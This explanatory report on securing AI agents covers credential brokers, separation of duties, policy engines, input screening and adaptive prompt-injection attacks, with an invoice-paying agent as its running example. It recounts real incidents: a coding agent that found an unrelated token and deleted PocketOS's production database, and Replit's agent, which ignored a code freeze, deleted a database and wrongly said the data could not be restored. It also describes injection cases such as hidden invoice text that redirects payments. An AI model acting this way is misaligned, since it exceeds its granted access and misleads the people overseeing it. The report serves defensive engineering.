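NIST is trying to close such gaps. Its February concept paper proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside organisations, leaving agents from untrusted outside sources for later. NIST also asked how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.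 In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, each agent should have an accountable identity that can be traced to whoever launched it, its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its permissions should stay separate from its decisions about what to attempt.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully meet all ten principles. It plans to publish a practice guide with tested example systems. Until then, a company can use the principles as design goals, but a supplier's claim to follow them doesn't mean much without evidence of how its product enforces each one.

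### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations. The founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest first-hand account about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

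The agent didn't have a credential for this, so it searched for one and found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. Crane says that neither he nor his colleagues knew it also worked for every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting a production volume. The agent deleted the volume with a single request, which took nine seconds and had no confirmation step. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

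The loss was smaller than it looked when Crane wrote. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Railway later recovered the data and changed its API so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours. The risk wasn't new. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a Railway employee answers a customer's question about a volume deleted on 13 April by explaining that deletions through the API are immediate and permanent. At the time, the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions through the website.

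A token that worked only for domains, or only in the staging environment, would have prevented the deletion, because Railway would have refused the request whatever the model was trying to do. A nightly backup at another provider wouldn't have prevented the deletion, but PocketOS would have lost at most about a day of bookings and wouldn't have had to wait for Railway to find out whether it could recover any data.

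Crane mostly blames the two vendors. He says Railway offered no way to narrow a token by operation, environment or resource. Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* lists role-based access for environments among its existing protections, but also says the company is improving how customers limit tokens. Crane's complaint about the missing confirmation step seems fair, but PocketOS also left a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway. A company can find overly powerful credentials in advance by taking each one an agent might reach and trying a forbidden operation with it on a disposable resource.

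When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. The post's title refers to this reply. A model's later account of its actions is weak evidence of what caused them, but this one fits Crane's statement that written rules against destructive operations were in place, and those rules didn't stop the deletion.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

PocketOS's agent could use the token because the agent could read it. A credential broker prevents this by keeping credentials where the agent can't read them. When the invoice agent proposes a payment, the harness sends the request to the broker without any password or token. The broker confirms which agent is calling, obtains a short-lived credential for that one call, attaches it and forwards the request to the bank. Hidden text in an invoice can't make the model reveal the credential, because the credential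 is never in the model's input.

Brokers are especially useful for older services that accept only a permanent API key, because no other arrangement keeps the key away from the agent. They can also restrict an agent more narrowly than the service's own permissions allow. If PocketOS had kept its Railway token in a broker that forwarded only domain requests, the agent could not have used the token's other permissions.

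A badly designed broker can make security worse. Thakker calls a broker that attaches credentials to any request the agent makes "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". Keeping the key in a vault on the agent's own machine adds very little security. If all agents share one credential, they cannot be told apart in the logs. A broker concentrates authority, so it needs a list of permitted destinations and separate permissions for each agent.

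People can also give credentials away. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user for more information partway through a task. NIST warns that someone could use this to request passwords, and the protocol advises against using it for sensitive information.

### Separating proposals from execution

Accountants have long practiced separation of duties, in which one person prepares a payment and another releases it. The practice suits agents well. Thakker would let an infrastructure agent open a proposed change and test it, but applying the change would require a separate permission and the same review as a human engineer's work. The invoice company could replace `create_payment` with `propose_payment`, which only writes a record. A separate payment service would hold the bank credential and pay after the record had passed its checks.

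*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), a September preprint by an independent researcher, measures how well it works to divide an agent's duties among four components. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a human. An executor runs approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. The planner can submit an action as a structured record with an operation, a file path and arguments, so the gate doesn't have to interpret shell commands. Each approval covers the exact bytes that will run and can be used only once.

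Jing tested eight versions of the system on 313 cases. The cases included 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 disguised dangerous commands, some of which wrote a file path in an unusual form. Five of the disguised commands could never have run, so the attack success rate below is the share of the other 117 that a version permitted.

| Version | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks refused |
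|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full separation of duties | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full separation plus an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Separation of duties helped a lot but still let through almost a third of the attacks, many of which the sandbox stopped. The sandbox also caused all of the lost utility. The gate permitted work in the workspace and the temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the current working directory, so it refused some tasks that the gate had approved. Applying the same folder permissions to both would probably recover some of the loss. The 11.1% loss is also uncertain because it represents six of 54 tasks. The simulation refused eleven, but Jing attributed five of those to simulation errors.

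The 7.7% comes from a simulated sandbox and needs more caution. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, five of 66 (7.6%) worked. The close match is largely luck, because the simulation had not predicted that any of those five would work.

Jing's scoring is also harsh because it counts a request for human approval as permission, on the assumption that an unsupervised agent may approve itself. Three language models whose only safeguard was an instruction to seek approval before anything dangerous permitted between 53 and 59 of 59 disguised commands. These counts include any requests for confirmation, so they describe a system with no human to refuse them. By the same standard, the version with the sandbox still permitted 23.0% of dangerous operations in a separate measure, which is consistent with 17 of the 74 openly dangerous ones.

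The bugs may be the most useful results for the invoice company. In an early version, an attacker could get a file approved, replace its contents and have the executor run the replacement. A later version accepted the same approval twice. When the system checked the file's exact bytes before execution, it blocked 90.3% of such attacks on approvals, up from 61.3%. An approval for the invoice agent to pay £4,200 to Northgate Paper should cover only that amount, account and invoice, and the payment service should mark the approval as used.

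Jing also cites a warning from an industry analysis that agents can defeat separation of duties by routing approvals through one another. A second agent that reads the same invoice and runs on the same model isn't an independent approver, since the hidden text may well mislead both. The tests covered one Windows machine and no multi-agent systems, so they don't measure how often that would happen.

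### The cost of narrow permissions

Each limit will sometimes block legitimate work. If the invoice agent can open only one folder, it fails when it needs a supplier's price list stored in another. Someone has to notice the failure, decide whether the access is justified, and change the permission. They have to do this again for every new supplier system and kind of task.

That creates constant pressure to grant too much access. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's procurement example, the organisation gave its agent broad access "to reduce friction", and the invoice agent got access to the whole shared drive for the same reason.

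Asking a person to approve each extra permission only moves the burden to that person. NIST compares the result to attacks in which thieves send login prompts to someone's phone until the person taps "allow". In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), Rudolf Rojas of the US Department of Agriculture says he wouldn't give an agent his own privileges, but doubts that agencies can keep a person involved at every step after staff cuts. A Customs and Border Protection official at the same event insisted that a human always be involved.

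Rojas is probably right about routine steps, as long as the permissions are narrow. The company can save its staff's attention for requests to widen them. SpruceID, an identity company, suggested to NIST that an agent lacking a permission should send a request the approver can understand without the rest of the conversation. The invoice agent's request could name the price list, the invoice it is needed for and the supplier, with the facts taken from company records. The approver could then grant access to that one file for an hour. If the agent keeps making the same request, the owner should consider adding the file's folder to its standing permissions, which still gives it much less access than opening the whole drive.

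## Checking each action before it runs

Permissions limit which tools the invoice agent can use, but an agent that may propose payments can still propose the wrong one. The company therefore needs software that checks each tool call and its arguments before the call reaches the payment service. The main component is a policy engine, which runs outside the model and allows, refuses or holds each proposed action according to written rules.

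Suppose hidden text in an invoice has led the model to propose a payment of £4,200 to a thief. The checkpoint works through the call in five steps:

1. Parse the call. The software reads the tool's name and arguments and refuses anything that doesn't fit the tool's schema. If the model has added an `approved_by` field of its own, the call stops here.
2. Check types and ranges. The amount has to be a positive number of pounds with two decimal places. `4.200` could mean £4.20 or, in much of Europe, £4,200, so the software refuses it and doesn't guess.
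3. Resolve references. The software works out what each name actually refers to. The path `invoices/../payroll/salaries.xlsx` begins in the permitted folder, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so it leads to the payroll. For a payment, the software looks up the supplier and finds the account on file.
4. Consult the policy engine, which applies the rules to the resolved values and to facts from the company's own records.
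5. Allow the call, refuse it, or hold it for a person. If the verdict is to allow, the payment service executes exactly the values that the software checked.

A rule that compared only the text of the path would approve the payroll file, so step 3 has to come before step 4. Jing tested fifteen families of disguised paths, including shortened Windows file names and links that point to another folder.

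An argument is safest when the model doesn't supply it. If `propose_payment` takes an invoice number and an amount but no account number, the payment service looks up the account in the supplier database, and the model can't pass it the thief's account number. The payment service can also write the reference line itself, so the model can't use that line to leak a few salaries with each transfer.

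### When the check itself fails

At some point the supplier database will fail to respond, or the policy file will contain an error. The checkpoint has to block the action in those cases, which engineers call failing closed. If it let the action through, an attacker could disable the check by overloading the database. Jing's benchmark includes 32 cases of this kind, such as a missing policy or a log that the system can't write to.

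The same choice arises when no rule covers a call. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks the call. SEAgent, the system presented in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), allows it. If the firm behind the supplier database adds a tool for editing bank details, Progent blocks the tool until someone writes a rule for it, while SEAgent lets it run unless an existing rule covers it. Blocking is the better default for an agent that handles money.

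Refusal stops all of the company's payments while the database is down. That is tolerable for invoices due in 30 days, but refusal would be a poor default for a system that has to shut down an overheating machine.

### Why the model can't authorise its own actions

If the model checks its own call, the text that led it to propose a bad payment is still in its input and can lead it to approve the payment too. The model can still be useful as a checker because it has already processed the invoice and may handle cases that a set of rules doesn't anticipate.

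Models also judge the same case inconsistently. Jing gave three models the same 150 cases five times each, at the setting that should make their output most repeatable. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. One model treated the words "please execute this" as authorisation and permitted every dangerous operation.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) distinguishes influencing an action from authorising it. Outside text may supply details for a task the user requested but not add new actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can take the file's identifier from a search result. If the result also contains a request to send a copy to another address, that is a new action the user never authorised. The paper's system applies this principle, and in each of its four main test settings, at most 0.63%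 of attack attempts reached the attacker's goal. The system still relies partly on a model's judgement, so this measured rate is not a guarantee.

### An allowed tool with an attacker's argument

The simplest policy is a list of allowed tools. It doesn't protect against the hidden text in the invoice, because the agent is supposed to call `propose_payment` and the attacker changes only where the money goes. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) call this within-tool hijacking in *ToolFence*.

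Ji and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness in a much stronger defence called CaMeL, which fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any outside text. In their test, a homeowner asks an agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker adds a line with a different ID to the message. The agent makes exactly the calls it planned, reading the message and then granting access, but it grants access to the attacker.

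Li and colleagues measured how much argument checks contribute by removing them from their own system, ToolFence. They ran the test on Agent Security Bench (ASB), a benchmark of simulated attacks, using the model Llama 3.3 70B. With no defence, 45.4% of attack attempts succeeded. The full system cut that to 5.1%, but without the argument checks the rate rose to 24.0%. The checks had little effect on legitimate work, as the agent completed 44.3% of its legitimate tasks under attack with them and 45.0% without them.

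Even a careful check of where arguments came from misses some wrong ones. In a separate test on simulated banking tasks, ToolFence admitted five unauthorised proposals, all from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. Similarly, a thief could phone Priya at the invoice company and persuade her to type in "Northgate Paper's new account". The number would then come from an authorised user, so to catch it the software would have to compare it with the number on the supplier's record and check how long that number has been on record.

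### Four ways to write the rules

In Progent, a rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum amount or a list of recipients. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else, and proposes changes as the task goes on. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

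$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A policy change can take effect without approval only if it allows no call that the old policy blocked. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two policies. Suppose the current policy lets the agent pay Northgate Paper up to £5,000. A change that lowers the limit to £4,200 takes effect at once. A change that adds a second account, or replaces the existing one, needs approval.

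*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language of the same name in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, the software checks whether the recipient is a verified family member, and if not, the user has to confirm the transfer. Other responses stop the agent, run a different action, or have the model re-examine its plan. The last of these is weaker, for the reasons above. A programmer writes each check as ordinary code, so it can consult a supplier database or anything else a program can reach.

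SEAgent uses mandatory access control, a long-standing approach in which system-wide rules bind every user and program. People label each tool by properties such as whether it reads outside content, whether it changes anything and how sensitive it is. The rules forbid certain paths between labels. For example, one rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive action that writes or executes something after the agent has read unfiltered outside content. Such a rule covers new tools as soon as someone has labelled them. For some rules, SEAgent can prompt the user instead of refusing the action. The user can then choose "Always allow this pattern", which adds a permanent exception and makes the control less than fully mandatory.

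In ToolFence, a model turns the user's request into narrow permissions. Each permission specifies the tool, the source of every sensitive argument, the stage of the task and the number of uses. Ordinary software checks every tool call against these permissions. If the agent needs a step that no permission covers, a separate model reviews the agent's request.

Three of the four teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted attacks. In the table, the attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeeded, and utility is the share of legitimate tasks the system completed when no attack was under way.

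| System | What a rule can express | Who writes it | Attack success rate | Utility | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Conditions on a tool's arguments | A model, alongside any fixed rules that people add | 39.9% to 1.0% (AgentDojo) | Roughly unchanged | No figure given |
| AgentSpec | Any condition that a programmer can code, on any event the software can detect | People, or a model in a separate test | No test of planted instructions; completion of hazardous robot tasks fell to 0% | 58.6% to 54.3% on safe robot tasks | Milliseconds |
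| SEAgent | Paths between labelled tools, agents and databases, plus patterns in arguments | People, with a model drafting the labels | 39.1% to 0% (AgentDojo) | No AgentDojo figure | 3 to 6 milliseconds on average for policy checks |
| ToolFence | Source of each argument, stage of the task, number of uses | A model | 21.2% to 0% (AgentDojo, model Qwen3-max) | 66.3% to 64.3% | Tasks take 1.63 times as long |

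The table doesn't rank the systems, because each team tested its own and used different models and selections of attacks. The differences in models and attacks are also why the undefended rates vary.

SEAgent's 0% is the least informative of these results. Ji and colleagues measured security on AgentDojo but usefulness on other benchmarks, so it is unclear how many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks the rules would have blocked. The rule about outside content would block every payment by the invoice agent, because every invoice arrives in an email from outside. SEAgent raised only two false alarms on one of those other benchmarks, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia, and Ji and colleagues suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted. If the company labelled its accounts mailbox as trusted, the rule would no longer protect the company from malicious emails sent there.

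AgentSpec's results have a different limit, because Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from detailed descriptions of the same dangers they then tested. The results show that the language can express such rules, but a company has to think of the dangers in advance.

ToolFence has the best evidence of its effect on utility and delay, because Li and colleagues measured both on the same benchmark as attacks. It did much worse against attacks that spread their instructions over several records in a long task, which still succeeded in 29.4% of attempts with Qwen3-max, down from 76.3% with no defence. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker can make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the work, so the reviewing model grants too broad a permission.

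### Hand-written and model-written policies

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes hand-written policies as error-prone and warns that when a model updates the policy, hostile text in a tool's output may lead it to loosen the rules.

Progent's solver detects every such loosening, but that helps only if somebody then refuses it. Shi and colleagues tested the worst case by approving every expansion automatically, and the attack success rate on AgentDojo was still only 1.0%, compared with 2.5% under the initial policy without updates. In their tests, attacks that specifically told the model to widen the policy raised the rate only slightly.

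Model-written rules seem to miss things that a person who knows the system would catch. On ASB, 3.9% of attacks succeeded against Progent's model-written policies and none succeeded against hand-written ones. Most of the failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, so a person who knew which tools to trust had an advantage. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for a robot. The rules were right 95.56% of the times they intervened, but they caught only 70.96% of the risky cases.

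People also write rules that flag harmless programs. Wang and colleagues tested a coding agent using rules they had written by hand. The rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers judged 58 of them harmless after inspection. Those 58 included all 24 programs that one rule had flagged for a risky way of loading data.

Whether people or a model should write the policy depends mostly on how varied the work is. A personal assistant may get a different request every hour, too many for anyone to write a policy for each. The invoice agent does the same job every day, so the company should write its policy by hand. People can then read the policy, test it against sample payments whenever it changes, and calculate the most it could cost them, which they couldn't do in advance if a model rewrote the rules during the task. A model can still tighten the policy for one job, for example by limiting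 the agent to one supplier when Priya asks about a single invoice. Progent supports this combination because a fixed rule that forbids a call takes precedence over anything the model writes.

### A policy for the invoice agent

The policy below puts the company's decisions about payments into rules. The syntax is invented and the sums are illustrative.

```
# Apply refuse rules first, then hold rules, then allow rules.
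# Refuse any call that matches no rule.

refuse propose_payment if
    the account is not the one on file for this supplier
    or this invoice already has a payment, finished or pending
    or no purchase order has enough left to cover the amount

hold propose_payment for approval if
    the amount is over £5,000
    or automatic payments in the last 24 hours,
       including pending ones and this one, exceed £20,000
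    or the account on file is new or changed in the last 30 days

allow propose_payment if
    the amount is over £0
```

The model supplies only the invoice number and the amount. Every other fact comes from the company's records, and the agent's login can't edit those records.

Now suppose an attacker fully controls the agent and can make it propose any payment at any moment. Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the payments that go out without approval in one 24-hour period. The policy requires

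$$0 < a_i \le 5{,}000 \quad\text{and}\quad a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n \le 20{,}000$$

The company can therefore lose at most £20,000 in that period. The attacker can take that much with four payments of £5,000, and splitting the money into smaller payments doesn't increase the total. The purchase-order rule can lower the limit, for example to £12,000 if the company has only that much in open orders with eligible suppliers.

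The 30-day rule limits who can receive the money. A thief who emails the company today gets nothing, because the thief's account isn't on file. To profit, a thief would need a real supplier's help, or would have to break into a supplier's portal, change the bank details and wait 30 days without anyone noticing. The company can make that wait much riskier by notifying the supplier of any change through the contact details that were on file before it.

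The £20,000 limit works only if the software counts payments correctly. If the limit reset at midnight, an attacker could take £20,000 at 23:59 and another £20,000 two minutes later, so the policy uses a moving 24-hour window. The software must also reserve the money at the same moment as it checks the total. Otherwise, if £15,000 has already gone out and two requests for £5,000 arrive together, both can pass because each is checked against the £15,000 total, and the total reaches £25,000. ToolFence checks and reserves in a single step to prevent this.

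The loss also grows until someone notices. If nobody looks for $T$ hours, the maximum is

$$L(T) = 20{,}000 \times \left(\lfloor T/24 \rfloor + 1\right)$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. From six o'clock on Friday evening to six on Monday morning is 60 hours, so a weekend attack could cost £60,000. The company could bring that down by setting a lower limit for weekends. None of these figures includes payments that a person approves.

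### Catching honest mistakes

The same limits cap the damage from an agent that is merely wrong, but a company also wants to prevent small errors that fall well within them, such as the double payment to Northgate Paper after the bank's late confirmation.

Duplicate detection prevents this if it counts payments whose outcome nobody knows yet. ToolFence handles this well by reserving one of a call's permitted uses before the call runs. A successful call uses it up. If the software can verify that nothing happened, it makes the use available again. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place until someone establishes what happened. For the invoice agent, the first £4,200 payment would stay pending and the policy would refuse the second. The payment service should also send the bank the same unique reference with every retry, so the bank can recognise the repeat. The software also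 has to treat "INV-0042" and "inv 42" from the same supplier as the same invoice, or a supplier's reminder will look like a new bill.

A dry run shows what an action would do without carrying it out. Suppose a supplier's spreadsheet lists prices in pence and the agent reads them as pounds. A bill for £42.00 becomes £4,200, which is under the limit. A dry run of the day's payments would list that amount beside the supplier's usual bill, and the software could hold any payment more than, say, three times the usual sum. The live run must then use exactly the payments in the dry run, because the check doesn't cover any payments the agent drafts again.

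Staging a change means applying it in steps, with a chance to stop between them. The payment service could collect approved payments and release them at four o'clock, giving staff a few hours to cancel a transfer that would be hard to reverse once sent. Similarly, a deletion can hide a record at first and erase it later. Railway introduced a 48-hour delay of this kind after an agent deleted PocketOS's database. Undo works only if the agent can't also destroy the means of recovery. PocketOS kept backups in the same volume as the database, and the agent destroyed those too.

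Rate limits catch an agent that is stuck in a loop. A company with 300 invoices a month handles about 14 on a working day, so a limit of ten payments an hour would rarely interrupt legitimate payments. When the agent reaches the limit, the software should stop the agent and alert the owner. If the software only makes the agent wait, the loop can continue all night.

When an instruction is the only safeguard, an agent can still take a forbidden action, as a widely reported case from July 2025 shows. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted his production database anyway, then incorrectly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion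 unacceptable and announced an automatic separation between development and production databases.

Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to the agent. An enforced freeze would remove the agent's permission to write to the production database, or add a rule that refuses every such write while a switch is on. Only a person should be able to reach that switch. The agent also gave wrong advice about recovery. Because an agent's account of what is possible may be false, people need a recovery procedure that they have tested themselves to use after an incident.

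### Holding an action for a person

Some payments are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, and for these the policy engine's third verdict is to hold the action until a person decides. The quality of that decision depends on what the person sees. "Pay Northgate Paper £7,500 for paper supplies, as agreed" is the agent's own explanation, and an attacker may have written it. A useful request for the invoice company would show the following, all taken from its records:

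- the rule that caused the hold, for example "amount over £5,000"
- the supplier, the account on file, and the date that account last changed
- the invoice itself, next to the purchase order
- the last few payments to the same supplier
- what will happen if nobody answers, which should be that the request expires and no money moves.

The agent's explanation can appear below these facts, labelled as the agent's. If the bank details have changed recently, the approver should also phone the supplier on the number the company had on file before the change.

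The approver shouldn't be the person who made the request, or anyone who can edit suppliers' bank details, since either could then complete a fraud alone. The company can set limits by seniority, so that Priya's manager approves payments up to £25,000 and the finance director approves anything larger. Staff need to give approvals in a system that the agent's login can't open. If they approve payments by replying to an email in the accounts mailbox, the agent can read the requests, and anyone who can send a convincing email can try to answer them.

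The harder problem is that people stop reading permission prompts. Li and colleagues report that users accept the vast majority of them, citing a March 2026 post from Anthropic about its coding agent. Most requests are legitimate, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, but it does mean that users learn to expect to say yes.

An approver can check each request more carefully when there are fewer of them. For example, if the company holds all 300 payments a month for approval and one payment a year is fraudulent, the approver sees one bad request in 3,600. If the policy holds only 20 payments a month, and the fraudulent one is among them, the approver sees one in 240. At three minutes each, reviewing 300 requests takes 15 hours a month, while reviewing 20 takes one hour and leaves an approver who can reasonably be expected to phone a supplier.

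Automatic checks can take over most of the routine decisions. In Progent, only 6% of the changes that the model proposed to its policy widened it and so needed approval, though this figure doesn't measure how many prompts a user would see in a day. Li and colleagues found that letting fixed rules settle the clear cases first, instead of having a model judge every action, reduced the model's decisions from 2.8 to 0.9 per task and the share of successful attacks on ASB from 7.0% to 5.1%. With a human approver in place of the model, the same arrangement would remove about two-thirds of the questions. A sandbox also reduces the need for approval, because an action that can't affect anything outside it usually needs none.

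There is much less evidence on how well people decide once a request reaches them. Shi and colleagues report that manual approval reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 0%, but they assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never permit payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject a malicious address. When every request was approved, the rate was 1.0%. A real reviewer would probably fall between the two on that benchmark, where the rules provided nearly all the protection before anyone was asked. In the AgentSpec tests, Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 flagged programs themselves and allowed 58, or 17%. They were experts with time to read the code, and they knew that the test consisted of risky instructions, advantages that an accounts clerk at the end of the month does not have.

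The company can test its own approvers. Once or twice a month, the software could add a test request to the queue, such as a payment to an account that changed the day before, and block the payment even if someone approves it. If people do approve it, the company is holding too many payments for approval, or the screen doesn't show the approver what matters.

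## Screening the text an agent reads

The payment policy limits the harm a hostile invoice can cause after the model reads it. A company can also act earlier, by keeping hostile text out of the model's input or by making the model less likely to follow it. Some of these defenses are ordinary input validation, which works much as it does for any program that accepts files from strangers. The others rely on language models and are far less dependable.

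### Ordinary input validation

Conventional checks test things that software can settle without understanding the text, such as the size of a file. For the invoice agent they might look like this (the limits are illustrative):

| Check | Rule | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| File type | Accept PDFs and one structured invoice format, judged by the file's contents and not its name | A PDF with hostile wording |
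| Size | Hold anything over 5 MB or ten pages | A short hostile message |
| Active content | Remove scripts, macros, embedded files and links to outside images | Plain text |
| Hidden text | Pass on only what a person could see on the page | Instructions in plain view |
| Sender | Check that the sending domain is genuine and is the one on the supplier's record | Email from a supplier's hijacked mailbox |
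| Format | Accept the invoice number, order number, date and amount as separate fields | False values, and anything in a free-text field |

To remove hidden text, software can turn each page into an image and then recognise the letters in it. The white-on-white line about a new bank account disappears because it isn't visible in the image. This process sometimes misreads a digit, so the software should compare the recognised text with the text stored in the file. A large difference is a good reason to hold the invoice.

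Three email standards cover most of sender authentication. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a domain's signature to the message, which shows that nobody has altered the signed parts on the way. DMARC checks that the domain confirmed by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the sender address the reader sees. A thief who registers a domain that looks like Northgate Paper's can pass all three checks because he owns the look-alike domain, so the rule also compares the sender's domain with the one in the supplier's record.

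Fixed formats are the strongest check here, because a field that accepts only a number can't contain instructions for the model. But the company mainly needs the agent for untidy invoices, where free text is unavoidable, and validation protects it least on those.

### Marking, flagging and training

Marking leaves hostile text in place but tells the model where it came from. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists one marking technique, spotlighting, among Microsoft's defences. The harness may put delimiters around a document's text, insert a special character between words, or encode the whole document in another alphabet. The standing instructions tell the model to treat marked text as data. Using a new random delimiter for each document stops a sender from forging the closing mark.

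The mark still works only if the model follows it, and Ye and colleagues' work on roles showed that a text's style can easily outweigh its label. If the text is encoded, a model that decodes badly may also get an amount wrong. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested spotlighting on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using five sets of fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark. Spotlighting reduced the attacker's average success rate only from 33.3% to 29.1% of attacked tasks.

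A classifier scores how likely a piece of text is to contain an injection. If the score passes a threshold, the harness deletes the text, stops the task or holds the document for a person to review. Most of these classifiers are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Anthropic runs classifiers on what its browser agent reads to detect commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive parts of a page. When they detect one, it adjusts the model's behaviour.

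Classifiers miss text that looks like normal business, such as a payment request in a fraudulent invoice, because they have no supplier database to check it against. Using a larger model as the detector doesn't remove the problem. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* points out that the detector has to process the same hostile content, so attackers can manipulate it too.

Training changes the model itself. It takes in example tasks with planted instructions and produces a model with new weights, which then needs no extra software when it runs. The main methods teach different lessons:

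- Instruction hierarchy teaches the model to rank instructions by the role the harness gives them, with tool output at the bottom.
- StruQ puts the prompt and the data in separate channels and trains the model to respond as it would have if the data contained no planted instruction.
- SecAlign gives the model pairs of responses, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the planted instruction, and makes the first more likely relative to the second. Meta SecAlign uses the same approach to produce models intended for agents.

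The invoice company can't do any of this to a model it rents, so it depends on the developer. It also gets no warning when the model ignores an injection without reporting it.

A trained model can still fail on attacks unlike those in its training. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B was trained to follow an instruction hierarchy, yet He and colleagues found that fixed attacks succeeded on an average of 47.3% of attacked tasks. Training can also make a model worse at ordinary work. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on one collection of attacks, the share of ordinary tasks it completed with no attack present fell from 40.2% to 15.5%. They suspect that this kind of training teaches a model to refuse or stop whenever data sounds like a command. Such a model would be of little use for processing invoices, since an invoice is a request for payment.

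### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Researchers have mostly tested such defences on fixed collections of known attacks, but a real attacker can change an attack that fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, therefore tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or adjusts using knowledge of the defence. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

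The team ran automated attackers that proposed a text, observed how the defended system reacted, and tried again. The team also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

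These are some of the results on AgentDojo with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The attack columns give the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker succeeded, and the adaptive search had up to 800 tries per task.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Legitimate tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74.2% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75.3% |
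| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 72.2% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 58.8% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 39.2% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 39.2% |

PIGuard lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks by 26 to 39 percentage points across the four models in the test, but it also kept the agent from doing a large part of its ordinary work. Adding more filters doesn't solve the problem either, since the attacks still got through when Nasr and colleagues combined several.

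People were better at this than the automated search. The participants collectively broke all 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search broke 69%.

The test deliberately gave the attacker advantages. Against classifiers, for example, the search received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which a thief emailing the invoice company would not get. The test was meant to show whether a defence could be broken, not how much time or money that would take. The adaptive column is therefore closer to what a determined attacker could do, and the fixed column is closer to what happens when someone reuses an old attack.

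### When more training attacks don't help

Developers now commonly run an automated attacker against their own model, collect every attack that works, and train the model on those attacks. He et al. tested the expectation that a bigger collection produces a stronger model, using two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

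The researchers then trained models on each collection and tested them with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 AgentDojo tasks. The table shows how many tasks the most successful attack broke, so lower numbers are better for the defender.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
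| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
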